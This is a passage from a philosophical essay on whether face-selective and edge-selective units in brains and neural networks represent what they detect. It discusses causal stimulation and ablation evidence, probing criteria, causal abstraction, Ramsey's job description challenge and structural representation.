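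Newsome and Edmond Paré had already tried the reverse in 1988, destroying small parts of MT with a chemical. Afterwards the monkeys needed a much larger share of the dots to move together before they could judge the direction. They could still detect faint contrast about as well as before, so the loss was specific to motion. The monkeys largely recovered over the following weeks, presumably because other areas took over. The recovery shows that a system can use a region without strictly needing it.

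The evidence on faces is similar. In 2006 Seyed-Reza Afraz, Roozbeh Kiani and Hossein Esteky trained monkeys to decide whether a noisy picture showed a face or something else. Stimulating face-selective sites in the inferior temporal cortex made the monkeys more likely to choose "face", and stimulating other sites did not. The effect was stronger where the cells were more selective. Baker and colleagues cite evidence that damage to the fusiform face area in people impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities.

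In 2017, Gerwin Schalk and colleagues, including Nancy Kanwisher, tested the area directly in a patient whose surgeons had placed strips of electrodes along his fusiform gyri for medical reasons. The team first recorded which electrodes responded most to faces and which to colour, and then passed current through them one at a time while he looked at various objects. When they stimulated the face-selective sites, he reported seeing an illusory face on top of whatever he was looking at. When they stimulated a nearby site that responded most to colour, he reported seeing rainbows. He noticed no other change in the objects.

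Schalk and colleagues presented this result as a response to James Haxby's finding that the face-selective region also carries information about objects such as scissors and chairs. If the brain used that information, one might expect stimulation of the region to change how scissors and chairs look too, but it did not. They concluded that the region's causal role is specific to faces, and warned against assuming that the brain uses whatever a scientist can decode.

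The positive half of this result is much better supported than the negative half. If a current makes someone see a face where there is none, that is strong evidence that activity in the stimulated area affects the perception of faces. But a current excites thousands of cells together, and the information about scissors lay in a fine pattern of more and less active places, so the experiment may not have tested whether the brain uses that pattern. The experiment also had only one patient, who could report only the changes he noticed.

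### The units a network seemed not to need

Early ablation results in artificial networks appeared to count against detectors. In 2018 Ari Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind measured how selective each unit was for a single category. They took the unit's average response to the category that activated it most, subtracted its average response to all the others, and divided by the sum of the two averages. A unit that averages 8 for its top category and 2 for the others scores (8 − 2)/(8 + 2), or 0.6, and one that responds only to its top category scores 1. They then deleted units and measured how much the network's overall performance on its task fell.

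A unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much deleting it reduced the network's performance. Networks that did well on new pictures depended less on any single unit than networks that had memorised their training pictures. Morcos and colleagues suggested that selective units might not be necessary for good performance. If so, the units that researchers had picked out and named because they were easy to interpret might have little to do with how the networks worked.

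Bolei Zhou, David Bau and colleagues replied the same year, after repeating the ablations on networks trained on large collections of photographs. They confirmed that deleting one unit barely affects overall accuracy and that selectivity does not predict this small effect. But by measuring each category separately, they also found that deleting a unit could sharply reduce accuracy on a few categories, and that selectivity predicted these losses well. The two results are compatible because, in a network with 1,000 equally common categories, losing one category completely would lower overall accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

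In 2020 Bau and colleagues published a clearer case, from a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They ranked the 512 units in a late layer by how much the network's recognition of ski resorts depended on each. Deleting the top four, which matched things like snow and mountains, cut its accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from about 81 to 64 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and deleting the top 20 reduced accuracy nearly to that level. When they kept those 20 and deleted the other 492, accuracy was still about 78 per cent.

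The 2018 conclusion was too strong, although the measurements behind it held up. Testing whether a network uses a unit requires checking what it uses the unit for, because an average over all categories can hide the unit's effect on particular ones. The later work also does not show that every label is correct, since a "snow" unit that the network needs might detect white slopes instead.

### Harding's three criteria

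In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) tries to turn philosophers' common requirements for a representation into tests for networks. She writes about language models, but the tests also apply to networks that process images. In her example, a model called BERT has to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that BERT mistook "waltzes" for a verb, which makes sense only if some state inside BERT represents parts of speech. Harding proposes three criteria for a state to represent a property: the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information to do its task, and the state could misrepresent the property.

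A researcher divides the network at some layer. The layers up to and including that one turn an input into a list of numbers, called the activation vector, and the later layers turn that vector into an output.

The test for information uses a probe, a small separate program that someone trains to predict the property from the vector. The researcher tries the probe on inputs it did not see in training and measures its average error in bits. That error cannot, on average, be smaller than the uncertainty that really remains once one knows the vector, so

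information in the vector ≥ uncertainty beforehand − the probe's average error.

In the photograph example, the uncertainty about whether there is a face was 0.47 bits. If a probe that reads the face unit has an average error of 0.25 bits, the unit carries at least 0.22 bits. The exact figure was 0.27, so this probe misses 0.05 bits. A successful probe therefore proves that the information is there, but a failed probe proves much less because a better one might have succeeded.

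Harding proposes a counterfactual test of whether a system uses the information a vector carries about a property. The experimenter alters the vector for one input so that it carries less information about the property but is otherwise unchanged. If the system was using that information, it should then perform worse at its task.

Nobody knows how the later layers read the vector, so a researcher might erase everything one probe relies on but leave a second copy that the later layers use. Harding proposes erasing the information for every successful probe, treating each probe as a stand-in for a way the later layers might read the vector. The amount of information a vector gives a probe depends on how certain the probe's prediction is, whether or not it is correct. If the choice is between "noun" and "verb", the probe gets the least information when its prediction is fifty-fifty and the most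 when it is completely confident. The alteration therefore has to push all the successful probes towards fifty-fifty. In practice, a researcher can only approximate doing this for every successful probe. They can also only approximately preserve the rest of the vector's information, because removing "noun" may disturb it.

To test for misrepresentation, the intervention has to change the label that later layers use for the input, not just make it less clear. Harding defines two such interventions, modify and correct. In BERT, modifying would mean shifting the vector for a sentence that BERT handles well until a noun in it reads as a verb, then checking whether the judgement gets worse. Correcting would mean shifting the vector for the sentence about John until "waltzes" reads as a noun, then checking whether BERT accepts the sentence. If it does, the researcher has good reason to think the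 mislabelling caused the wrong judgement.

Harding offers the three criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as a definition. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which sets out conditions for attributing beliefs to language models, treats the misrepresentation criterion as redundant for its purposes.

### What changing "same" must do to the answer

Geiger and colleagues give a worked example that shows how much a causal test can require. In the task, each card shows two shapes and two faces. The right answer is "yes" if the shapes match and the faces have the same expression, or if both pairs differ. Otherwise, it is "no". Psychologists have used a version of this task to test abstract thinking in children and animals.

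One hypothesis is that a child or a network does this with a three-step circuit that checks whether the shapes match, checks whether the faces match, and answers "yes" if the two results agree. Under this hypothesis, an intermediate variable represents whether the faces match. If it does, forcing the variable to its opposite value must change the answer exactly as changing one of the faces would.

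| Shapes | Faces on the card | Normal answer | Value forced on "the faces match" | Answer must become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | yes | false | no |
| differ | match | no | false | yes |
| match | differ | no | true | yes |
| differ | differ | yes | true | no |

Forcing the variable to "false" must change "yes" to "no" on some cards and "no" to "yes" on others, depending on the shapes. A state that only pushed the network towards "no" would pass a crude test of use, because it would affect the answers, but it would fail this test because it could not change "no" to "yes".

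Geiger and colleagues give a small network, with weights set by hand, that passes. Write each shape and each expression as 0 or 1, and call the four inputs x₁ to x₄. The first layer has four units, each of which subtracts one input from its partner and replaces a negative result with zero:

max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁), max(0, x₃ − x₄), max(0, x₄ − x₃).

If the faces match, the third and fourth units are both 0. If they differ, one of the two is 1. Let a be the sum of the first two units, which is 1 if the shapes differ and 0 if they match, and let b be the same for the faces. The remaining layers compute

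output = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b)),

and the network's answer is "yes" if the output is zero. When both pairs match, this gives 0. When both differ, it gives 0 − 1.98, which becomes 0. When only one pair differs, it gives 1 − 0.99, or 0.01, and the answer is "no".

The network normally answers "yes" to a card with two diamonds and two smiling faces. We then run a second card with one smiling and one frowning face, save the outputs of the third and fourth units (1 and 0), and substitute them while the network processes the first card. This makes b 1 and the output 0.01, so the answer changes to "no", although both faces on the first card are smiling. If the first card has a diamond and a circle instead of two diamonds, the normal answer is "no". The same substitution then makes a and b both 1 and the output 0, so the answer changes to "yes". These results are what the first two rows of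 the table require, and the network meets the requirements of the other two rows in the same way.

Geiger and colleagues call this relation causal abstraction. Suppose someone alters the network, runs it and translates the outcome into the circuit's terms. The circuit is a correct simplified description of the network if translating the alteration first and then running the circuit always gives the same result. Geiger and colleagues also apply Harding's criteria to the variable for the faces. In normal runs, the variable matches the facts perfectly, and the circuit needs it to get the right answer. When someone forces it to "false" while the card shows two smiling faces, the incorrect value leads to an incorrect answer.

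The same network shows why ablation can be hard to interpret. Silencing the third and fourth units sets both to zero, which is their value when the faces match. The network then treats every pair of faces as matching, instead of answering at random as it might if the ablation had only removed the information about the faces. Its answers are therefore wrong whenever the faces differ. Silencing only the third unit causes errors on 4 of the 16 possible cards, those where the first face has the value 1 and the second has 0. Someone who tested few cards of that kind might conclude that the unit did nothing.

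Geiger and others searched a network trained on the task for separate groups of units that served as the circuit's variables and found none. They found the variables after rotating the space of the units' activities, which let them intervene on weighted combinations of many units. But researchers who look for variables in combinations need to limit which combinations they allow. Geiger and colleagues discuss a 2025 theorem by Denis Sutter and others about networks that solve a task, are large enough, and have layers that lose almost no information. For any algorithm that solves the task, some way of recombining the units makes such a network count as an implementation of that algorithm. The required recombinations are so contrived that Sutter's group could not find them by training, even though they knew the recombinations existed.

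A researcher who tries enough complicated ways of dividing up a network's activity can find nearly any variable in it. Restricting the search to weighted sums helps, and the researcher can also test the variable on inputs that weren't used in the search. If a variable found with pairs of faces really means "these two match", the network should also be able to use it for pairs of arrows, as long as it can tell an up arrow from a down arrow.

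### What causal use leaves undecided

In *Do retinal neurons also represent somatosensory inputs?*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2023) argue that a neuron's responses cannot establish what it represents. Pressing gently on the side of a closed eye makes a person see a patch of light, because the pressure makes the retina's output cells fire. Going by responses alone, we would have to say that these cells represent both light and pressure, since that fits the recordings better than light alone. Neuroscientists would find that absurd. Similarly, alcohol affects the activity of the balance system in the inner ear, but nobody thinks that this system represents how much a person has drunk.

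Showing that the brain uses some activity does not settle what the activity represents. The brain uses the activity produced by pressure on the eye, and the person sees a light. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein imagine a sea creature whose receptors respond to both light and touch, and which swims towards whichever side is active, regardless of the cause. They argue that the purpose of the receptors might settle what they represent. If the creature's ancestors found food in well-lit water, and swimming towards a touch never helped them, the receptors are for light and their response to touch is a side effect. They concede that there is no clear-cut way to find out what a part of an organism is for. Two scientists may agree about every response of a neuron that fires for long, thin shapes and still disagree over whether it represents snakes, which would make its response to a garden hose an error,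 or long, thin shapes, which would make that response correct.

A more general problem is that every working part of a machine affects what the machine does. In the edge filter from the first section, the pixels, multiplications, threshold and pooling all affect the final label. If causal use were enough, "representation" would just mean "part that does something". William Ramsey has complained that researchers studying neural networks count practically anything between input and output as a representation. In response, Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes that a state represents a feature if four conditions hold: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it lets the system behave reliably with respect to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. These conditions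 exclude information that has no bearing on the behaviour. A printed map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory as well as the streets, but a walker's behaviour has nothing to do with the ink, so the map represents only the streets.

It is less clear that the four conditions exclude the beta cells of the pancreas, which Poldrack conceded to the critics. Those cells carry information about blood sugar and release insulin when it rises, which keeps it within limits across meals, fasts and exercise. When disease destroys the cells, this control fails. Yetman allows any organised physical thing to count as a system, so the cells appear to meet all four. Anyone who still denies that a beta cell represents blood sugar needs a requirement beyond causal use, and the face unit would have to meet it too.

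## Whether a single detector can stand in for what it detects

A beta cell carries information about blood sugar and helps control it, but neither fact seems to make the cell a representation of blood sugar. Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, argues that anyone who calls a state a representation must explain how that state functions as one within its system. He calls this the job description challenge.

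### The job description challenge

In his opening chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, Ramsey compares the challenge to one about pumps. Suppose a biologist claims that some organ contains a pump. When we ask how the structure works as a pump, the biologist says only that it absorbs a chemical. A pump moves material from one place to another, so the biologist has described something more like a sponge. In the same way, a neuroscientist who posits a representation must describe something that does what a representation does.

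Whether a detector can stand in for what it detects is a different question from what gives a representation its content. The needle of a compass depends on magnetic north, and this dependence fixes what the needle indicates. But the compass serves as a representation because people use the needle to find out which way they are facing. Someone could fully understand the magnetism without knowing what a compass is for. Ramsey complains that philosophers have worked mostly on content and have often assumed that a theory of content would also explain how a state comes to function as a representation.

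A cell in the visual cortex has no person to read it, as a compass does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett has pointed out that if every representation needs an interpreter who understands it, a psychologist who puts representations in the head must also put an interpreter there, and then explain the interpreter's mind. We can avoid this problem only if the job description is one that a mechanism could fulfil.

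Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, draws two constraints from Ramsey's discussion. One is that the job that qualifies something as a representation must resemble what we ordinarily think representations, such as maps, memories and hand signals, do. Ramsey imagines a scientist with a "representational theory of diseases" who uses the word "representation" for viruses and bacteria. When challenged, the scientist replies that these representations do important explanatory work. They do that work only as viruses and bacteria, so the theory contains no representations.

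Ward calls the other requirement the Goldilocks Constraint, because the job must be neither too easy nor too hard. Ramsey's example of a definition that is too loose comes from Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence. Newell held that X designates Y, relative to some process, if the process takes X as input and then behaves in a way that depends on Y. Ramsey points out that his digestion takes in a beer and then behaves in a way that depends on what he has already eaten, so the beer would designate his lunch. A definition that required a conscious reader would be too strict, because it would exclude everything in the brain.

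Ramsey admits that these constraints leave room for judgement. He thinks our ordinary notion of representation is a cluster of loosely related ideas that share no single essence, so we have to look at what a state does and decide whether it seems like representing. His case against detectors therefore depends on how far people agree with him about his examples.

### What a stand-in does

According to Ward, most philosophers agree that a representation stands in for something else, but they disagree about what standing in requires. One influential answer comes from Chris Swoyer's 1991 work on surrogative reasoning, in which we reason about one thing by using another in its place.

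A map is the clearest example of one thing standing in for another. Suppose a visitor in a hotel room wants to walk to a museum and has a map on which one centimetre stands for 250 metres. The route over the bridge measures 8 centimetres and the road around the lake measures 11, so the walks are 2 kilometres and 2.75 kilometres, and she chooses the bridge. She has learned which route is shorter by measuring the map, without seeing either route. If the city demolished the bridge last week, the same reasoning will lead her to a riverbank where she can't cross.

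A state plays the surrogate role when a system uses it as a stand-in for something in order to reason about that thing or act on it. Many philosophers, including John Haugeland (1991), hold that a stand-in must be able to work when the thing itself is absent. In Ward's example, a state that represents a bagel must be able to occur when no bagel is in front of you and you are only imagining one. Philosophers call such a state decouplable.

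A causal mediator only passes an effect along, as a doorbell's wire does between the button and the bell. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* describes decoupling from specific stimulus conditions as a popular way to tell representations from causal mediators.

### The argument against detectors

Ramsey's argument has four steps:

1. A state is a representation only if it does a job that we can recognise as representing.
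2. What makes a state a detector is that some condition in the world reliably triggers it.
3. Many things that conditions reliably trigger do no such job.
4. So a state does not do the job of representing just by being a detector.

The third step depends on examples. The immune system reacts consistently to infections, but we wouldn't say that its role is to represent them. The firing pin of a gun moves when someone pulls the trigger, and iron rusts when it meets water and oxygen. If responses like these counted as representations, Ramsey says, the claim that the mind uses representations would become the "remarkably boring thesis" that it has states triggered by specific conditions.

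Beta cells, the case Poldrack conceded, are a better test than rust because their response to glucose is useful to the body. Anyone who thinks an edge cell represents edges because it responds to them usefully has to explain why a beta cell doesn't also represent glucose.

Artiga does not accept the third step, and argues that many such states in animals, plants and bacteria are genuine representations. His examples include the Venus flytrap, whose leaves close when something touches their trigger hairs, and mosquitoes that find people by their carbon dioxide, body heat and sweat compounds. Ramsey appeals to what we would naturally say, so a philosopher who is willing to say otherwise can resist the appeal, but would then have to accept representations almost everywhere in biology.

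The conclusion that detecting isn't enough for representing leaves open the possibility that some detectors also have another function. Ramsey goes further and describes detectors as relay switches, or causal mediators. That description fits only detectors that do nothing but respond and pass on a signal, so whether it applies depends on what the rest of the system does with the signal.

Engineers could mount the network from the running example behind a camera that swivels, and use further training to connect the face unit to the camera's motors in one of two ways. In the reflex camera, any output above the cut-off tilts the camera up by ten degrees and has no other effect. The memory camera stores the output along with the direction it was facing, and keeps both after the face has left the view. If a microphone later picks up a voice, the camera turns back to the stored direction. If a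 sensor detects that the door has opened in the meantime, the camera clears the store and turns to the door instead.

The face unit in the reflex camera is a relay in exactly Ramsey's sense. The memory camera is more like the visitor with her map, because it uses the stored value to deal with an absent person. If the person has climbed out of the window, the camera still turns back to the empty chair.

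Storing a signal isn't enough to make a detector stand in for what it detects. A staircase light on a timer stays on after someone presses the button, and nobody thinks the timer stands in for the finger. Combining signals isn't enough either, since a safe that opens only with two keys does that. The memory camera has a better claim because its stored value changes with what has probably happened to the person. The value persists while the door is shut and disappears when the person may have left.

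Even so, the face unit may not be what stands in for the face. While the face is out of view, later stages use the stored value, which the unit only supplied. For the unit itself to stand in for the face, it would have to stay active after the face had gone, and later stages would have to use that activity. Shi and colleagues' recordings don't show whether face cells in monkeys do this, because they measured responses to pictures, not what remained when a monkey had to act on a face it could no longer see. An experimenter could test this by hiding the face, checking whether the cell stays active, altering that activity and seeing whether the monkey's later choice changes.

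Some philosophers require less than this. Tyler Burge ties perception to constancies, such as seeing an object as the same size as it approaches and its image on the retina grows. Desimone and colleagues' face cells kept their preference when a picture changed in size or position, so they didn't depend entirely on the exact pattern of light. If that were enough, the unit in the reflex camera might qualify too, because it fires for both near and distant faces. But Ward points out that stimuli can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. An object one millimetre farther away produces a slightly different image, so almost any sensory state is unaffected by some differences. Burge doesn't offer constancy as an independent test of what represents.

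### Dretske and the recruited detector

Fred Dretske developed what Ramsey regards as the most careful defence of detectors. His 1981 book started from a connection derived from the mathematical theory of information, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, and also appealed to function. Salay (2011), in *Why Neurons Cannot be Detectors*, sets out three conditions from his 1988 book. An internal state X represents Y if

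- X is present or absent as Y is present or absent;
- this is because Y causes X, or is a necessary part of its cause; and
- the function of X in the system is to carry information about Y.

The last condition is the most important. Lightning, for instance, needs a large electrical field, but it does not have the function of carrying information about electrical fields.

Dretske says that a state can acquire the function of indicating something through learning or natural selection. He imagines an animal called Buster that can see a certain kind of dangerous object. At first, Buster has an internal signal that occurs when such an object is near but doesn't affect what he does. As he learns to avoid these objects, his brain connects the signal to avoidance movements. Dretske says that learning makes this connection because of what the signal indicates, so indicating the objects is now the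 signal's function.

Dretske's evolutionary example is a bacterium harmed by oxygen. It contains magnetosomes, tiny iron deposits that respond to magnetic north. Where the bacterium lives, magnetic north is also the direction of deeper water, which has little oxygen. Natural selection connected the magnetosomes to the bacterium's steering because of this link between north and low oxygen, so he takes them to represent the direction of oxygen-free water.

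Training a network looks like recruitment too. Suppose that the face unit feeds directly into the label "face" and that we follow the weight on that connection. After each photograph, backpropagation changes the weight by

step size × (correct answer − the network's probability) × the unit's output,

where the correct answer is 1 for a face and 0 for anything else. Let the step size be 0.01, let the network currently give "face" a probability of 0.3 on every photograph, and let the unit output 8 for faces and 1 for everything else. One photograph of a face then adds 0.01 × 0.7 × 8, or 0.056, to the weight. Nine other photographs each subtract 0.01 × 0.3 × 1, or 0.003, which makes 0.027. Over the ten photographs, the weight rises by 0.029. If the unit had output 1 for every photograph, the weight would have fallen by 0.020. So the connection grew because the unit responds more to faces than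 to other things, just as Dretske's account requires.

If training made the connections in both cameras for this reason, Dretske would say that the face unit represents faces in both. (He also uses the unit's function to explain how it could be in error.)

Ramsey replies that Dretske has not shown that the bacterium uses any information. In a 2003 paper that Salay quotes at length, he argues that one thing carries information about another only in the sense that someone could learn about the second from the first, even if the two have never been in contact. If a red box is bigger than a blue one, and the blue one is bigger than a green one, someone can measure the red box to learn an upper limit on the size of the green one. Salay gives the example of salt dissolving when water falls on it. A chemist could infer from this that a liquid is present, but the salt dissolves whether or not anyone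 does. Similarly, the magnetosomes make the bacterium swim in a useful direction without its propellers inferring anything from them.

In *Representation Re-construed*, Akagi (2018) picks out two more specific objections in Ramsey's book. The first is that a part with a purpose can malfunction without misrepresenting anything, as when a heart stops beating. The second is that a part can owe its place in a mechanism to the information it carries without having the job of carrying information. A plumber fits a float in a toilet cistern because the float rises with the water, but the float's job is to shut a valve.

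Ramsey's point about information is less persuasive than his point about jobs. Dretske does not need information to be an extra cause, since the calculation with the ten photographs uses only outputs and errors and still shows why a correlation with faces made the connection grow. But this explains how the unit came to have its place in the mechanism, and the float's place can be explained in the same way. In the reflex camera, the unit makes the camera tilt, and it would do so whether training or a careless engineer had connected it. Recruitment therefore doesn't make a relay a stand-in, though it may help settle what a stand-in represents.

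### Replies that look to the rest of the system

A detector's surroundings might make it a representation even if its history can't. Rupert (2018) answers critics who say that the states in theories like Dretske's never do anything as representations. According to Ward, Rupert denies that a scientific notion of representation must answer to the ordinary one, and holds that detectors are genuine representations when they are embedded in a cognitive system. That would explain why an edge cell differs from a firing pin. It might also exclude the beta cells, if the system controlling blood sugar isn't a cognitive one.

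Rupert has a point about ordinary notions, since physicists kept the word "atom", which once meant something indivisible, after they discovered that atoms have parts. Ramsey also allows technical notions of representation, but only if they overlap enough with the ordinary one. Otherwise, he thinks, scientists will call something a representation and then wrongly expect it to do what representations do, such as explain mistakes as false pictures of the world.

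The harder problem for Rupert is that cognitive systems also contain relays. When a bright light makes a person's pupils shrink, the signal passes through a chain of cells. The person can certainly think, but that doesn't show that every cell in the chain represents the light. Ward makes the general point that not every state in a system capable of representing is a representation. The face unit meets Rupert's condition in both versions if the camera is a cognitive system, and in neither if it isn't. So the condition doesn't distinguish a unit that tilts the camera from one whose output the camera keeps and works with.

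Rosa Cao, another philosopher who thinks Ramsey dismissed detectors too quickly, looks to the role a state plays in the system around it. Ruth Millikan offers one account of such a role. She holds that one part of a system produces a representation and another part consumes it, and that the representation helps the consumer do its job. On this account, a beta cell's release of insulin would represent high blood sugar only if other tissues treated it as a sign of high blood sugar, and were not just affected by it.

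It's clear enough what "treating as a sign" means when a monkey hears another monkey's alarm call and runs for cover, but it's hard to say what it means inside a brain. Ramsey objects that Millikan leaves this step unexplained for internal states, and that she seems to allow even the rush of adrenalin in a frightening situation to count as nearly representational. If any part that responds to a signal is a consumer, then the motor in the reflex camera consumes the face unit's output, and requiring a consumer excludes very little. If a consumer must do something more, such as combine the signal with others to deal with an absent thing, then only the memory camera has one. But that definition of a consumer relies on the surrogate role.

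### Seeing a system as an organism

Akagi thinks Ramsey has misdescribed the scientists he criticises. Neuroscientists don't say that firing pins or rusty nails represent anything, so they can't be following the rule that every reliable response is a representation. Akagi proposes that they follow a narrower rule, on which a state represents a condition if the condition reliably causes it and the state has a function in a mechanism that produces an organism's behaviour.

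A person sees something as an "organism", in the sense used here, when they attribute goals and behaviours to it and believe that the behaviours promote the goals and that mechanisms inside it produce the behaviours. The thing need not be alive. Akagi's borderline case is Herbert, a robot that wandered around a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1980s and collected empty drink cans. People who readily think of Herbert as wanting cans will also readily say that its sensors represent them. A gun doesn't seem to want anything, so the firing pin doesn't count as representing anything. The beta cells probably don't either, since Akagi separates the mechanisms that produce behaviour from the metabolic ones that keep the body in order.

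Akagi also explains why it might be useful to say that a cell represents something. An edge cell consumes glucose when it fires and also helps the animal find boundaries, but only the second description shows how the cell contributes to the animal's goals. Scientists mark that description as the important one when they say that the cell represents edges.

Akagi's account is plausible as a description of how scientists talk. He says explicitly that he is describing when people ascribe representations, not what distinguishes real representations from other states, so his account can't settle the dispute. Two engineers could agree about every wire in the reflex camera and disagree about whether the face unit represents anything, because only one of them finds it natural to think of the camera as wanting to look at people. The memory camera may encourage that way of thinking more, since it seems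 to search for someone, but the reflex camera would also meet Akagi's conditions as soon as anyone thought of its tilt as behaviour with a goal. He concedes that we lack a good account of when people should attribute goals and behaviours, as opposed to when they do.

### The charge of circularity

Salay thinks Ramsey could have gone further. She holds that Dretske's justification for treating neurons as detectors fails and that no other justification could succeed. By "detector" she means a primitive kind of representation, a state whose role is to carry information, so she isn't denying that cells respond selectively.

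Salay distinguishes concepts that depend on what a thing is like in itself from concepts that depend on its place in something larger. An atom with one proton is hydrogen wherever it is, but an ant is a worker only in a colony. She puts detectors in the second group. A magnetised rod moves towards metal, but it becomes a metal detector only when someone uses it to find metal. According to Salay, explaining a person's ability to represent things by pointing to detectors among their neurons is the same mistake as saying that a car's acceleration happens in its engine. The engine contributes to the acceleration, but the whole car accelerates, relative to the road.

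She considers the reply that neurons might be detectors within a larger network. The network would then have to use the information each neuron carries. But she says that using information already means having the ability to represent, which is what the neurons were supposed to explain.

The circle is easier to escape than Salay suggests. Dennett had much the same worry about interpreters, and he proposed breaking a clever interpreter down into less and less clever parts, until the remaining parts do things that need no understanding. The memory camera shows how that might work. It keeps a value, clears it if the door opens, and turns when it detects a voice, and an engineer could build each of these simple steps. The comparison with ants can also be used against her argument, since a worker ant really is a worker even though it is a component of its colony.

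Still, her argument shows that nobody can tell from the face unit's responses and incoming weights whether it has the role of carrying information, because the unit could be identical in both cameras.

Salay ends with the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who said that he and his colleagues tried for more than ten years to interpret patterns of neural activity as snapshots of smells, and that they made progress with their data only after giving up the idea of representation. This is one scientist's account of his own work, and it concerns patterns of activity across many places, not single cells. Still, it shows that the idea of representation can hinder research, which is some reason not to assume that a selective cell must represent something.

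### Whether the reflex is an instruction

Some representations specify what to do rather than describe how things are. Ward's examples include a blueprint and the footprints painted on the floor of an airport body scanner, which show people where to stand. So even if the face unit in the reflex camera doesn't represent a face, it might represent a command, such as "tilt up".

Ward argues that a state that merely produces a behaviour should not count as a command. She calls such a state a trigger and treats it as the action-side counterpart of a detector. A nerve cell running from the spinal cord to a muscle makes the muscle contract, but there is no need to say that it tells the muscle to contract, just as the heart does not instruct the blood to deliver oxygen.

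On her account, a state that shapes behaviour is a representation only if it can bring about the same outcome through different behaviours. One example is activity in the premotor cortex, a part of the brain involved in preparing movements. A monkey can grasp something with different fingers or from different starting positions, and the activity leads to whichever movement the object and the hand require. Saying that the activity represents grasping helps to explain how the monkey reliably gets hold of things in varying conditions. The state only needs to have this capacity, so one that has always produced the same movement still meets the condition if it would produce another after the monkey lost a finger.

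The reflex camera fails this test because its face unit always causes the same ten-degree tilt, even when the face is on the left or the tilt moves the face out of view. Ward would call the unit a trigger, which is less than an instruction.

A more flexible camera might do better. Suppose the unit's output makes the camera do whatever brings the face to the centre of the picture, whether turning left, tilting down, or rolling along the floor to see past a pillar. The outcome is now constant while the behaviour varies. But Ward also requires the state to make a specific contribution, meaning roughly that fine changes in the state lead to fine changes in the outcome. She adds this requirement to rule out activity in the cerebellum that helps someone throw a ball by keeping them balanced but doesn't represent the throw. If the face unit's output determines only whether the camera moves, and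 other units determine where it ends up looking, the face unit probably isn't specific enough. A state that set the target would be a better candidate for the instruction.

The test also depends on how finely we distinguish behaviours. The spinal nerve cell contacts its muscle at many points, and releasing its chemical signal at different points could count as different ways of causing a contraction. Likewise, the reflex camera's motor might draw more current when its bearings are cold, which could count as a different behaviour. Ward sketches but does not develop two ways to exclude such differences. We could count only the differences that matter to the researchers' explanation, although what represents would then depend partly on what they want to explain. Or we could count only the variations that the consumer of the signal responds to differently, but then we again have to say what a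 consumer is.

Philosophers who follow David Lewis appear to reach the opposite verdict about the reflex camera. They study simple games in which a sender observes the world and sends a signal to a receiver, who then acts. Several of them say that a signal is more like a command the more rigidly the receiver's action follows it, and by that measure the reflex camera's signal is a perfect command. Ward answers that they assume the signal is a representation and ask only which kind it is. If rigidity were enough to make something a representation, the heart's contractions would count as commands to the blood.

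Millikan describes signals that report and command at once, and someone might claim that the reflex camera's unit represents both "there is a face" and "tilt up." Ward's argument doesn't rule out the report, because she takes no position on whether detectors can represent. But the unit's only effect is to tilt the camera, so the report would add nothing to what the command does.

The memory camera's stored value does have such a role. It makes the camera turn if there is a voice and do nothing if there is silence, so it doesn't dictate any one action. It resembles what the philosopher Kim Sterelny calls a decoupled representation, a state that tracks some aspect of the world without having the function of controlling a particular behaviour. Sterelny intends decoupled representations to correspond to our everyday notion of belief, and a single stored value is at best a very primitive example.

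## Whether groups of detectors work as a map

The memory camera keeps a single value, whereas the hotel visitor's map has many marks, and she relies on their arrangement. She can choose the shorter route because distances on the map match distances in the city. Similarly, a structural representation is a set of states whose relations to one another match relations among the things represented, and the system exploits that match.

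Ramsey thinks that structural representations meet his job description challenge, though he denies that detectors do. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, discusses one of Ramsey's examples, a toy car with an S-shaped groove inside it. As the car rolls forward, a rudder follows the groove and turns the wheels, steering the car around an S-shaped road. The groove guides the car just by having the same shape as the road, so nobody has to interpret it. If a group of edge cells worked like that, the group might represent edges even if no single cell did.

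### The usual conditions

The philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski proposed a widely used set of conditions, and later worked with Marcin Miłkowski on how structural representations differ from detectors. Facchin (2021), in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, sets out the conditions as follows:

- the vehicle is structurally similar to its target;
- the system exploits this similarity to guide its actions towards the target;
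- the vehicle is decouplable from the target, or usable in its absence;
- the system can detect errors in the representation.

When each part of the vehicle (v₁, v₂ and so on) is paired with a part of the target (t₁, t₂ and so on), the two are structurally similar if some relation R among the vehicle's parts is matched by a relation S among the target's parts. This means that whenever v₁ stands in R to v₂, t₁ stands in S to t₂, and likewise for every other pair. On the visitor's map, R might be "is to the left of" and S "is west of".

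Similarity alone isn't enough for representation, because it is too easy to find. Morgan points out that a map of the New York subway might match the connections among some group of neurons in your brain, but it doesn't represent them. Requiring that the similarity be exploited is supposed to solve this problem. People use the subway map to get around the subway, and they do better the more closely it matches the tracks.

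Gładziejewski's last condition is that the system can not only make errors but also detect them, much as a visitor who reaches a riverbank where the map shows a bridge can work out that the map is wrong. Facchin keeps this condition because it makes the account harder to trivialise, but he complains that nobody has given a substantial reason why representation needs it.

### Four units and one edge

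Suppose four units receive input from the same small patch of an image. They prefer edges at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, and each one's output is the squared cosine of the difference between the edge's angle and its preferred angle. An edge at 30 degrees then gives these outputs:

| Preferred angle | Output | Direction of arrow |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.75 | 0° (right) |
| 45° | 0.93 | 90° (up) |
| 90° | 0.25 | 180° (left) |
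| 135° | 0.07 | 270° (down) |

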